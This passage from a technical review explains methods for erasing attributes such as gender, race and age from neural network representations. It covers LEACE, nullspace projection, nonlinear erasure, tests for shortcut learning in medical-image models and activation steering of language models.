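For race, censoring removed almost half of the probe's advantage over guessing, and de-censoring restored about two thirds of that loss. *T* receives only the censored representation, so the recovered information about race must still have been in it, in a form that was harder for an ordinary probe to use.

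Song and Shmatikov conclude that such information "cannot be suppressed by censoring", but they had more success on the scene photographs with a method that penalises information about the input in general as well as about the attribute. It reduced the probe's accuracy to 2.29%, and de-censoring raised this only to 3.10%. The model's accuracy at telling indoors from outdoors fell by less than two points. On pictures of people's heads, though, the same method cut the model's accuracy at identifying the person from 77% to 30%.

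Both kinds of censoring need training examples that vary in the attribute, so neither would have worked on the gender classifiers that Song and Shmatikov trained on faces of a single race. A probe could still predict race from those classifiers' representations.

### Removing a direction

Other methods leave the trained network alone and edit its representations. The simplest removes the direction between two groups' averages. Suppose a representation has two activations, and the groups average (5, 6) and (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction of length 1 is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). To erase it, subtract from each person's representation the part that lies along *u*:

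*x*′ = *x* − (*u* · *x*)*u*.

For the first average, *u* · *x* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, and subtracting 7.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.32, −0.24). For the second, *u* · *x* is 2.8, and the subtraction also leaves (0.32, −0.24), so the two averages are now the same.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, get the direction from a probe instead. They train a linear probe, remove the direction of its weights, train another probe on what remains, and repeat. This is iterative nullspace projection. If *P*ᵢ is the table of numbers that removes the direction of probe *i*, the complete edit is

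*x*′ = *P*ₘ … *P*₁*P*₀*x*.

One round isn't enough, because several directions can each reveal part of the attribute. In the example, a probe might use only the first activation. Removing it would still leave the groups with different averages on the second activation, 6 and 2, so a new probe could separate them. A second round would remove that activation too, leaving nothing in this small representation. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each round shrinks the representation, eventually to zero.

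Removing an attribute may not require many rounds of projection. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that removing the difference between the male and female averages once made gender about as hard for linear probes to detect as 35 rounds of nullspace projection did, and disturbed the rest of the representation less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest edit that does this. Their formula is

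*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ),

where μ is the average representation of everyone. *W* rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, *P* picks out the part associated with the attribute, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant and make the group averages equal, this one changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance.

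After the edit, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss for an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses, as with the loss used in logistic regression. Replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction for their group therefore can't raise the expected loss. If the groups have the same average representation, a linear probe also gives them the same average prediction, so the replacement is a constant. If the averages differ, some linear probe can do better than a constant prediction.

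Matching the group averages protects against anyone who trains a linear probe in the usual way on people from the same population. The averages may no longer match in a different population, or if they were estimated from a small sample.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. If three people in one group have values of −1, −1 and 2, and three in another all have 0, both groups average 0. Logistic regression learns nothing from these values, but a rule that assigns everyone below −0.5 to the first group and everyone else to the second is right for five of the six. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages also don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5. In this example, ranking people from low to high gives an AUC of 0.67 for identifying the first group.

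A non-linear probe can learn many more such differences. For example, if the values are −3 and 3 in one group and −1 and 1 in the other, squaring them gives 9 for the first group and 1 for the second, and a neural network can learn to do something similar. LEACE removes at most one direction when it erases an attribute with two values, so a representation with hundreds of activations can still contain many differences of this kind.

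*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes equality across the whole population from equality among people with the same task label. Suppose women score one point higher than men among nurses and one point lower among surgeons, and the differences cancel out overall. LEACE would then have nothing to remove, but someone who knew each person's occupation could still use the score to predict gender.

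### Damage to the task

Removing a direction can also delete information that the model needs. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) tested a probe under conditions that made it as easy as possible to use only the target attribute's features, but the probe still gave some weight to other features. Erasure guided by such a probe removes a mixture of the attribute and whatever is correlated with it.

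The two-activation example shows both ways this can go wrong. Suppose the first activation measures the disease and the second measures age, and older patients are ill more often, so the averages differ by (3, 4). The projection makes the group averages equal, but it also removes some of the disease signal and leaves some of the age signal. A one-point rise in the disease activation now changes the representation by (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8 instead of 1. A one-point rise in the age activation still changes it by (−0.48, 0.36), which has length 0.6.

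Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition to protect the task. Let Σ_xz be the covariance between the representation and the attribute, which measures how they vary together, and Σ_xy the covariance between the representation and the task label. They require the projection *P* to satisfy

*P*Σ_xz = 0 and *P*Σ_xy = Σ_xy.

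If Σ_xy points along the first activation, the projection moves every point parallel to (3, 4) until its second activation is zero. Both group averages move to (0.5, 0), and a one-point rise in the disease activation remains a one-point rise.

The extra condition doesn't change the predictions of a linear classifier retrained after the projection without a penalty on large weights. The ordinary projection contains the same information on a smaller scale, so the classifier can compensate with larger weights. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions from such classifiers. The extra condition matters when large weights are penalised or when the rest of the model stays frozen.

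In tests with a penalty, their method kept more accuracy than LEACE as the association between being a professor and being a man grew stronger in the training data. But it can distort representations more and sometimes fails in the middle layers of a network.

### Matching whole distributions

To stop non-linear probes, an eraser has to match the groups' whole distributions, not just their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that does this. They measure the similarity of two representations with a kernel,

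*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. The gap between two groups is

average *k* within group 1 + average *k* within group 2 − 2 × average *k* between the groups.

Saillenfest and Lemberger choose how many dimensions to keep, then train the projection to make the gap between the distributions small. With unlimited data, this gap is zero only if the distributions are identical. The method worked better when they first applied a version of LEACE.

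They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. Before erasure, a probe on representations from BERT, an early language model from Google, identified gender with 99.4% accuracy and occupation with 80.0%. With 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions left, accuracy fell to 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for occupation. With 50 dimensions left, it was 54.1% for both. Always answering "male" would give about 54% accuracy for gender.

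Measures of how much of an attribute remains can disagree. A probe predicted gender more accurately (58.8%) after removal with FaRM, an older method, than after removal with the newer one. But the description length was also greater with FaRM (237,000 bits against 192,000), which suggests that gender was harder to extract.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure of dependence called HSIC:

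HSIC = trace(*KHLH*) / *n*².

*K* contains the similarity between each pair of people's representations, *L* contains the similarity between their attributes, and *H* subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when people who share an attribute tend to have similar representations. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if representation and attribute are independent. Obliviator trains a series of encoders to lower the HSIC between representation and attribute. The encoders are also trained to keep HSIC high between the new representation and the original one, and between the new representation and the task label if it is available.

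After the best earlier methods that Akbari and colleagues tested, non-linear probes still predicted the attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 points above guessing. Some of those methods map the representation into a richer space and erase the attribute linearly there, which blocks linear probes in that space but not other probes. Obliviator brought the probes down to about the level of guessing, but made the representation less useful for the task. This loss was larger when the method had no task labels, and when one dialect was much more common among happy tweets than among sad ones. It was smaller for representations from some newer language models, so part of it comes from how a model encodes the attribute and the task together, not from a link between them in the world.

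In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reported a cheaper method. An encoder *e* compresses the representation *x* into a code *z*, and a decoder *d* rebuilds *x* from *z* and the attribute *c*. Training minimises

average ‖*x* − *d*(*z*, *c*)‖² + λ HSIC(*z*, *c*).

The decoder gets the attribute separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. The first term favours a code that keeps everything else. The method needs no task labels.

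The table gives results for BERT's representations of the biographies.

| Method | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The comparison is rough because the first two rows come from a different version of the dataset and probably a weaker probe, while the other rows report the best of five training runs for each method. Still, erasing gender evidently doesn't require losing the 19 to 24 points lost with Obliviator, since Simai's team lost about 6 at a similar level of erasure. They also kept 76% accuracy for occupation with a newer model from DeepSeek, compared with 50% to 70% for Obliviator.

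On the tweets, Saillenfest and Lemberger cut accuracy at identifying dialect from 88.0% to 57.2%, while accuracy at identifying sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM removed more of the dialect information and kept more of the sentiment information, with accuracies of 53.7% and 73.9%. A projection can only discard whole directions, so it discards more than necessary if the network encodes dialect non-linearly. Simai and colleagues matched Obliviator's best results on one dialect benchmark and beat them on the other when little information about dialect remained.

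When the task and the attribute overlap, removing the attribute unavoidably removes some information useful for the task. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and 90% of the women are nurses and 10% are surgeons, while 10% of the men are nurses and 90% are surgeons. If a representation is independent of gender, any rule based on it must label the same share of women and men as nurses. Whatever that share is, the rule will be wrong about at least 40% of people, so no method that makes the representation independent of gender can keep accuracy above 60%. Simai and colleagues prove that their method loses nothing except the attribute under ideal conditions, but one of those conditions is that the attribute is independent of everything else in the representation. In their simulations, as that independence weakened, the resulting representation lost more of the information that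 overlapped with the attribute and kept the rest.

The same network can also steer, by decoding the code with a different value of *c*. After Simai's team converted women's biographies in this way, an existing gender classifier labelled 99.9% of them male. A simple shift by the difference between averages did equally well. In a related test on Llama 2, however, new probes identified the person's original gender with 78.1% accuracy before any change, 93.8% after the simple shift and 63.3% after decoding. The shift presumably made gender easier to detect because its direction depended on the person's original gender. As with adversarial training, the information can remain even when an existing classifier is fooled.

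### Erasure without attribute labels

All these methods require data on each person's attribute, at least during fitting. Organisations often don't have that information, or aren't allowed to collect it. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses people's descriptions of themselves instead. The data come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the task is to predict whether other users found an answer helpful.

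One method removes clues to an author's attributes from the representation of their answer, without needing labels for those attributes. For each answer, it computes a representation *x* of the question and answer and a representation *h* of the author's profile. It averages the products *xh*ᵀ over all answers to find the 50 directions in which *x* and *h* vary together most, and removes these from *x*. A profile that mentions working at a university in Nebraska, for example, contains clues to the author's country and status, even though nobody has labelled either.

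On the programming site Stack Overflow, the method lowered accuracy at predicting helpfulness from 69.2% to 67.5%. Removing 50 random directions lowered it by 0.4 points. On most of the sites and attributes tested, the method narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups about as much as erasure with labels did, or more. But Shao and colleagues didn't report whether probes could still predict the attributes afterwards, so the results don't show how much the method erased.

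The method also can't distinguish sensitive information from the rest of the profile. If experienced programmers describe their jobs in their profiles and also write better answers, it may delete signs of expertise along with signs of nationality. And it can't be expected to remove an attribute that people's profiles don't reveal.

### What "removed" can mean

For linear probes, "removed" can have an exact meaning, because LEACE is proven to leave them no better than guessing. For other probes, it usually means that the ones researchers tried did little better than guessing. Simai and colleagues tried several kinds on representations of tweets from which they had erased dialect. Guessing the dialect gives 50.1% accuracy. A neural network reached 52.9%, which on its own would have suggested that almost nothing was left, but a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%.

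They also tested for dependence directly by computing the HSIC on new tweets, shuffling the dialect labels 500 times, and checking whether the real value was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. They repeated this with 20 separate samples on each of two benchmarks. Before erasure, they detected dependence in every sample of 1,000 tweets. Afterwards, they detected it in none of the samples of 1,000, in 4 of 20 samples of 2,000, and in 10 or 13 of 20 samples of 5,000, depending on the benchmark. Chance alone would produce about one detection in 20 samples. Erasure had made the dependence much weaker but had not eliminated it. The remaining dependence may reveal very little about any one person and still be measurable across thousands of people.

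An attribute removed from one layer may also remain in others. When Song and Shmatikov censored only the last layers of a face network, earlier layers were still useful for identifying people. Strongly censoring the first layer prevented this but cut the network's accuracy at predicting gender by 45 points. Belrose and colleagues instead apply LEACE at every layer in turn. In a language model, later layers can partly undo a change to an earlier layer by drawing on the representations of unedited tokens, so Simai's team edited only the final layer.

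## Do image-based diagnoses depend on the encoded attribute?

Erasing age and sex from representations of medical images usually makes diagnoses less accurate. When Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from chest X-ray embeddings, the average AUC of their diagnostic classifiers fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. The obvious explanation is that the classifiers relied on these attributes, but there are others.

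Erasing information about age from a model that detects glaucoma in photographs of the retina could lower its accuracy for two different reasons. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, is more common in older people, so the model might use signs of age as a shortcut, and would then tend to flag healthy older patients. Alternatively, because glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, erasing age could also delete signs of the disease.

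### The matched erasure test

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) proposed a five-step test to distinguish shortcuts from overlaps. A shortcut helps only if age or sex predicts the disease among the patients being studied. An overlap is a property of the images, so it should persist even when age and sex do not predict the disease.

1. Train a logistic regression to predict the disease from a foundation model's frozen features, and measure its AUC on new patients.
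2. Erase sex and age by removing two directions, the difference between the average man and the average woman and the difference between the average patient aged 60 or over and the average younger one. Then retrain the classifier.
3. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the patients and repeat the erasure. This estimates the loss from removing two directions that have nothing to do with age or sex.
4. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years, and leave out everyone else.
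5. Repeat the first three steps on the pairs.

The two quantities of interest are

cost = AUC after erasure − AUC before erasure,

excess = cost on matched patients − average cost on the same patients with shuffled ages and sexes.

Negative values mean that erasure worsens performance. Sharma repeated the matching 20 times, with 20 shuffles each time, because a single set of pairs could be unrepresentative. An excess near zero suggests a shortcut, while a consistently negative excess suggests an overlap.

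Excluding suspected cases, the PAPILA set of retinal photographs covers 420 eyes from 210 patients, and 87 of the eyes have glaucoma. The healthy patients are younger, so age predicts the diagnosis. A classifier using features from RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, had an AUC of 0.826. Erasing age and sex from the features lowered the AUC by 0.057, more than any of 100 erasures that used shuffled age and sex labels.

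Sharma then matched 79 of the glaucoma eyes with healthy eyes on age alone, because matching on sex as well left too few pairs. Among these pairs, age and sex could no longer predict glaucoma (AUC 0.44), but the retrained classifier still reached an AUC of about 0.77. Erasing age and sex now raised the AUC by an average of 0.010, while the shuffled erasures lowered it by about 0.007. The excess was therefore 0.010 − (−0.007) = +0.017, with no sign of an overlap. For DINOv2, which had the largest drop in AUC on PAPILA (0.090), the drop was 0.003 among the matched pairs and the excess was +0.003.

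With 79 pairs, though, the test could miss a real loss. When Sharma repeated it on an earlier layer of DINOv2, the 95% confidence interval for the matched comparison ran from a loss of 0.033 to a gain of 0.029.

### Matching on sex as well

Sharma also tested glaucoma on ODIR-5K, a larger set of retinal photographs, and tested cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pleural effusion on NIH ChestX-ray14. These datasets were large enough to match on sex too.

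| Disease and dataset | Model | Cost, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | −0.057 | +0.017 | not run |
| | DINOv2 | −0.090 | +0.003 | not run |
| | Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.010 | not run |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | −0.022 | −0.0080 | −0.0003 |
| | DINOv2 | −0.008 | +0.0010 | −0.0009 |
| | Dual-IFM | −0.021 | −0.0030 | +0.0005 |
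| Cardiomegaly, NIH | RAD-DINO | −0.016 | −0.0017 | +0.0005 |
| | DINOv2-B | −0.026 | −0.0059 | 0.0000 |
| | DINOv2-L | −0.023 | −0.0080 | −0.0002 |
| Effusion, NIH | RAD-DINO | −0.013 | +0.0003 | +0.0004 |
| | DINOv2-B | −0.022 | −0.0004 | −0.0004 |
| | DINOv2-L | −0.016 | 0.0000 | +0.0003 |

Matching on age alone left a small but consistent loss in four cases: RETFound on ODIR-5K and all three models for cardiomegaly. Matching on sex as well removed the loss and barely changed the number of pairs, so the loss came from using sex to predict the disease. Matching on age alone would have led to the mistaken conclusion that the disease looks like ageing.

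Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains every performance drop in the table. But two of the results are inconclusive under the test's own rule, because the excess was negative in 12 of the 20 matchings for one and 17 for the other, though it was below 0.001 in both cases.

### Checks with planted answers

Sharma checked the test on real data altered so that the right answer was known. In one check, he kept all 316 glaucoma eyes in ODIR-5K and chose younger healthy eyes for comparison, which widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's drop in performance almost doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess after matching on age barely changed, from −0.006 to −0.005, as it should, because the test is meant to exclude the added association between age and glaucoma.

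In another check, he created an overlap between disease and age by shifting the features of diseased patients along the age direction, so that the features looked older whatever the patient's age. A shift of half a standard deviation produced an excess of −0.007 with RETFound on ODIR-5K and −0.024 with DINOv2-L on the cardiomegaly X-rays.

Sharma also made up six diseases that depended partly on the patient's true age but didn't look like ageing, so the correct verdict was a shortcut. The test was right for all six with RETFound's features, but with DINOv2's it gave the wrong verdict, an overlap, for three. The false excesses reached about −0.005, which Sharma takes as the limit of the test's resolution. One variant of this check, with ages matched to within a year, gave −0.006.

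The test can miss overlaps much larger than 0.005. A planted shift of a quarter of a standard deviation on ODIR-5K raised the performance loss from erasure among all patients from 0.022 to 0.081, yet the excess was only −0.004. Sharma attributes this to the retrained classifier rebuilding much of the erased signal from correlated directions. Without the planted shift, the losses on ODIR-5K were at most 0.022, so an overlap could account for all of them without the test detecting it. The evidence for cardiomegaly is stronger, because the same shift in those X-rays raised the loss by only 0.025 and still produced an excess of −0.010, well outside the resolution limit.

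### A third explanation

A cost can also vanish after matching when there was neither a shortcut nor an overlap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows why by splitting the covariance between a representation *x* and an attribute into two parts:

average covariance within the ill and healthy groups + *q*(1 − *q*)(μ_ill − μ_healthy)(ρ_ill − ρ_healthy).

Here *q* is the share of people who are ill, μ is a group's average representation and ρ is the share of a group with the attribute. The second part points from healthy to ill, so if older people are ill more often, the "age direction" contains some of the disease signal, even if the disease looks nothing like ageing.

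Suppose the first of two activations is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, and the second is 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones, with a little noise in both. A classifier that uses only the first activation is nearly perfect and ignores age. If 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones are ill, older patients average (0.8, 1) and younger ones (0.2, 0), so the age direction is the difference, (0.6, 1). After erasing it, the only score a classifier can still use is the first activation minus 0.6 times the second. An ill older patient now scores 0.4 and a healthy younger one scores 0. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, so noise will more often rank the healthy patient above the ill one.

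Matching makes the disease equally common in both age groups, so the age direction becomes (0, 1) and erasing it does not reduce performance. By the matched test, this would count as a shortcut, although the original classifier never used age.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that the effect can be large. In X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Erasing information about the tube with LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Erasing only the tube-related differences between images with the same diagnosis reduced it to 0.865. Most of the drop therefore came from erasing the part of the tube direction that reflects the diagnosis.

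For PAPILA, other evidence supports the view that the classifiers used age as a shortcut. Among healthy eyes, their glaucoma scores rose with age (correlations of 0.26 to 0.30). A classifier that ignored age would show no such correlation. On ODIR-5K, the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.11.

An ophthalmologist who did not know the scores or ages also examined the 10 healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest RETFound scores and the 10 with the lowest. The patients with high scores were 15 years older on average, but the hollow in the optic disc, which widens in glaucoma, was about the same size in both groups. She rated the quality of 17 of the photographs and found five of eight in the high-score group fair or poor, compared with none of nine in the low-score group. The classifier may therefore have been responding partly to blurred or hazy photographs, which could be more common among older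 patients.

### Strong encoding and weak reliance

How strongly a model encodes age is a poor predictor of how much its diagnoses depend on age. On PAPILA, a linear probe on RETFound's features explained 65% of the variation in age, compared with 34% for DINOv2's, yet erasing age from the features reduced DINOv2's diagnostic performance more. On ODIR-5K, erasure reduced DINOv2's performance the least of the models tested. Sharma concludes that reliance depends on how the disease is related to age and sex in the classifier's training data.

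In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale. They used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, six frozen models, 24 patient attributes and 10 findings, such as fluid in the lungs. For each attribute, they fitted a linear regression to predict the embedding from the attribute, subtracted the prediction from the embedding, and retrained a linear classifier for each finding.

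| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to decode, but removing it made almost no difference to performance. Age was also strongly encoded, and removing it lowered performance by an average of 0.012.

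The best predictor of the fall was the odds ratio between attribute and finding, which is how many times higher the odds of the finding are for people with the attribute. The size of its logarithm explained 51% of the variation across all 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model. Encoding strength added less than one percentage point. The attributes ranked in nearly the same order in all six models, so the ranking seems to come from the data rather than from any particular model. However, removing age caused a fall eight times as large as removing race, even though the logarithm was about the same size on average for both (0.23 for age and 0.24 for race). Kim and colleagues note that the associations with race were concentrated in a few findings.

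This study doesn't separate shortcuts from overlaps, because it didn't match patients. Heart failure often enlarges the heart and puts fluid in the lungs, so removing information about it probably also removes signs of the findings themselves. The small effect for sex is also an average over ten findings, which could hide a larger effect on one of them. Sharma's results for cardiomegaly suggest this can happen, though they come from a different dataset.

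Both studies retrain the classifier after erasure, so they measure whether it needs the attribute. A classifier that uses sex when it is available might do just as well with other features after sex is erased.

### Non-linear classifiers and fine-tuning

Both studies use linear erasure, so their results apply to linear classifiers. After Sharma erased age with LEACE, linear probes did no better than chance at predicting whether a patient was 60 or over. A small neural network could still predict this from RETFound's features on ODIR-5K, with an AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.722 before erasure. In Kim's study, a neural network predicted sex from the edited embeddings with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. A non-linear diagnostic classifier could therefore still use these attributes after linear erasure. Sharma tried a neural network as the disease classifier, but it was too inaccurate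 on the matched PAPILA eyes to be informative.

Hospitals are also likely to fine-tune a foundation model (train it further on their own task) rather than leave its features frozen. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks of layers, three times on each retinal dataset. On PAPILA, the correlation between glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, and the difference in AUC between all eyes and age-matched eyes rose from 0.04 to about 0.10. The overall AUC hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed both increases.

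On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, and the gain persisted on age-matched eyes. ODIR-5K is larger than PAPILA and its glaucoma labels are less closely associated with age, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded or matched on. Sharma didn't match patients on hospital or camera, and the retinal datasets don't record ethnicity. The diagnoses in ODIR-5K and the NIH dataset came from text searches, which can be wrong.

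### Retraining networks to encode more or less

An earlier test varies how strongly a network encodes the attribute during training and checks whether its errors change too. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) added a second output to a diagnostic network to predict the patient's age. During training, this output could push the shared layers to encode more about age or, with the sign of the push reversed, less. The researchers trained five networks at each of 25 strengths of push, 125 in all.

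Brown's team then measured how well a linear probe could predict age from each network and how much the network's true and false positive rates varied with age. If networks that encode age more strongly are consistently less fair by this second measure, the team infers that the networks use age as a shortcut.

For pleural effusion in the NIH X-rays, the test was run on three versions of the training data. The correlations are negative when there is a shortcut, because a larger error in predicting age means weaker encoding.

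| Training data | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original (patients with effusion 3 years older on average) | −0.22 |
| Biased (11 years older) | −0.67 |
| Balanced (ages matched approximately) | +0.12, not significant |

The original data therefore led to a weak shortcut, in line with Sharma's verdict on effusion in the same collection.

The experiment also gives direct evidence that encoding an attribute doesn't necessarily mean relying on it. Brown's team compared networks whose probes were equally good at predicting age, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

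In a set of skin photographs, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. The network diagnosing acne encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on this unfairness (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). The cause may have been something else, such as acne looking different in older people.

For race, the test did find a shortcut. Networks that encoded more about whether a CheXpert patient was Black or White tended to be less fair in detecting cardiomegaly (correlation 0.47). Some networks that encoded less were fairer than the original and just as accurate. Because the test changed the encoding, it gives stronger evidence than a probe can that a diagnostic network can depend on race.

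Sharma and Brown's team define "shortcut" somewhat differently. Sharma counts any benefit a network gets from the association between age and disease, even if the association also holds among a hospital's future patients. Brown's team counts only effects that make a network less fair without improving its accuracy much, because using age can be legitimate when age really does affect a person's risk.

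Brown and colleagues' test applies to whole networks rather than to simple classifiers on frozen features, but it requires training many versions of the network. It can detect a shortcut but not measure its strength, and they warn that it is unreliable if the versions don't vary widely in how strongly they encode the attribute.

A third design would edit the image to change the patient's apparent age or sex. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) describes generating 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, to test a classifier for pleural effusion. This avoids the need to find matching patients, but the generated images have to change the signs of age and sex without changing the signs of disease. It is hard to say what such an image should look like when some features are signs of both.

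## Does suppressing the attribute change what language models say?

In the studies of medical images, researchers retrained a classifier after each erasure. With language models, researchers usually leave the weights unchanged, edit the activations while the model generates text, and compare the answers with and without the edit. This comes closer to testing whether the unmodified model relies on the attribute.

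### Three ways to edit a direction

Each method starts from a direction *u* of length 1, often the one between two groups' averages. At a chosen layer, researchers can change an activation vector *h* in one of these ways:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction, *h*′ = *h* + α*u*, which pushes every input towards the first group.
- Ablation deletes the part of *h* that lies along the direction, using the same projection as for erasure.
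- Affine editing resets that part to a neutral value *b*, *h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h* − *b*)*u*.

The neutral value is usually the midpoint between the groups' averages. In the earlier example, where the averages were (5, 6) and (2, 2), affine editing would move both to (3.5, 4). Ablation moved both to (0.32, −0.24), which is far from either group and may be unlike anything the model normally computes.

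If steering changes a model's answer, the later layers can respond to the direction, but the direction may still have no effect at the strengths that occur in ordinary use. Ablation tests ordinary use better because it removes only what was already present along the direction, although that can include information other than the attribute.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this kind of removal to test whether a probe's accuracy for a property predicts how much the model relies on that property. They studied grammatical properties rather than personal attributes. Using iterative nullspace projection, they removed one property at a time from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

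| Property | Probe accuracy | Always naming the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
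| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The random control matters most for grammatical role. Removing grammatical role took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions was almost as damaging. Removing parts of speech did much more harm than the random control did, so BERT does use that information. Probes could also detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no harm.

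Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between how accurately probes detect a property and how much removing it harms BERT's predictions, but this depends on how the probes are scored. If the six properties are ranked by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation with the harm is about 0.77. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that probes can detect information a model doesn't need, because probes beat that baseline by about 25 points and removing the information did not harm BERT's predictions. However, the input in that test included the word BERT had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

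### Steering the user model

Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat with their probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the activations towards opposite kinds of user, such as an adolescent and an older adult. They then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its intended user. It matched every pair correctly for age and education, 97% of pairs for socioeconomic status and 93% for gender.

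A random push would also change the answers, but it wouldn't make them fit a particular kind of user, so the matching test also serves as a control. These scores come from the control probes. The reading probes detected the attributes slightly better but steered the answers less well, with success rates of 80% to 93%.

Some of the changes would be hard for a user to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers changed its internal model of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. But the researchers had chosen questions whose answers were likely to vary with the user, and they changed the activations in ten layers at once, so the success rates don't show how often the user model affects an ordinary chat.

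Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered their models while asking them to guess facts about the user. As they steered harder along the race direction, the models' guess about where the user's parents came from shifted from France to Nigeria or the reverse. Steering along the gender direction shifted the guess about the user's first name between Luna and Max.

Their career-advice test is closer to ordinary use, but it involved no steering. They gave GPT-5 and GPT-OSS pairs of jobs, 200 in all, each with one stereotypically male job and one stereotypically female job, and asked which would suit the user. When the user asked "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined to choose over 98% of the time. In another version, the instructions that precede the chat mentioned a sport the user plays, as if the chatbot remembered it. GPT-5 then answered, and recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of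 cases for sports associated with men and 62.5% for sports associated with women. Judging by a caption in the paper, the second figure may instead be the share of stereotypically female jobs, which would make the gap larger.

GPT-5 therefore used a gendered cue after refusing to use a stated gender. The experiment doesn't show that a representation of gender caused this, because the researchers couldn't edit GPT-5's activations to test it, and a sport such as boxing may also suggest strength or a taste for risk.

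Cues can also conflict with what users say about themselves. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models inferred users' attributes from stereotypical cues and, for some groups, continued to do so after the user stated a different identity. Using a trained probe to steer the activations towards the stated identity reduced the problem.

### A direction that can matter but normally doesn't

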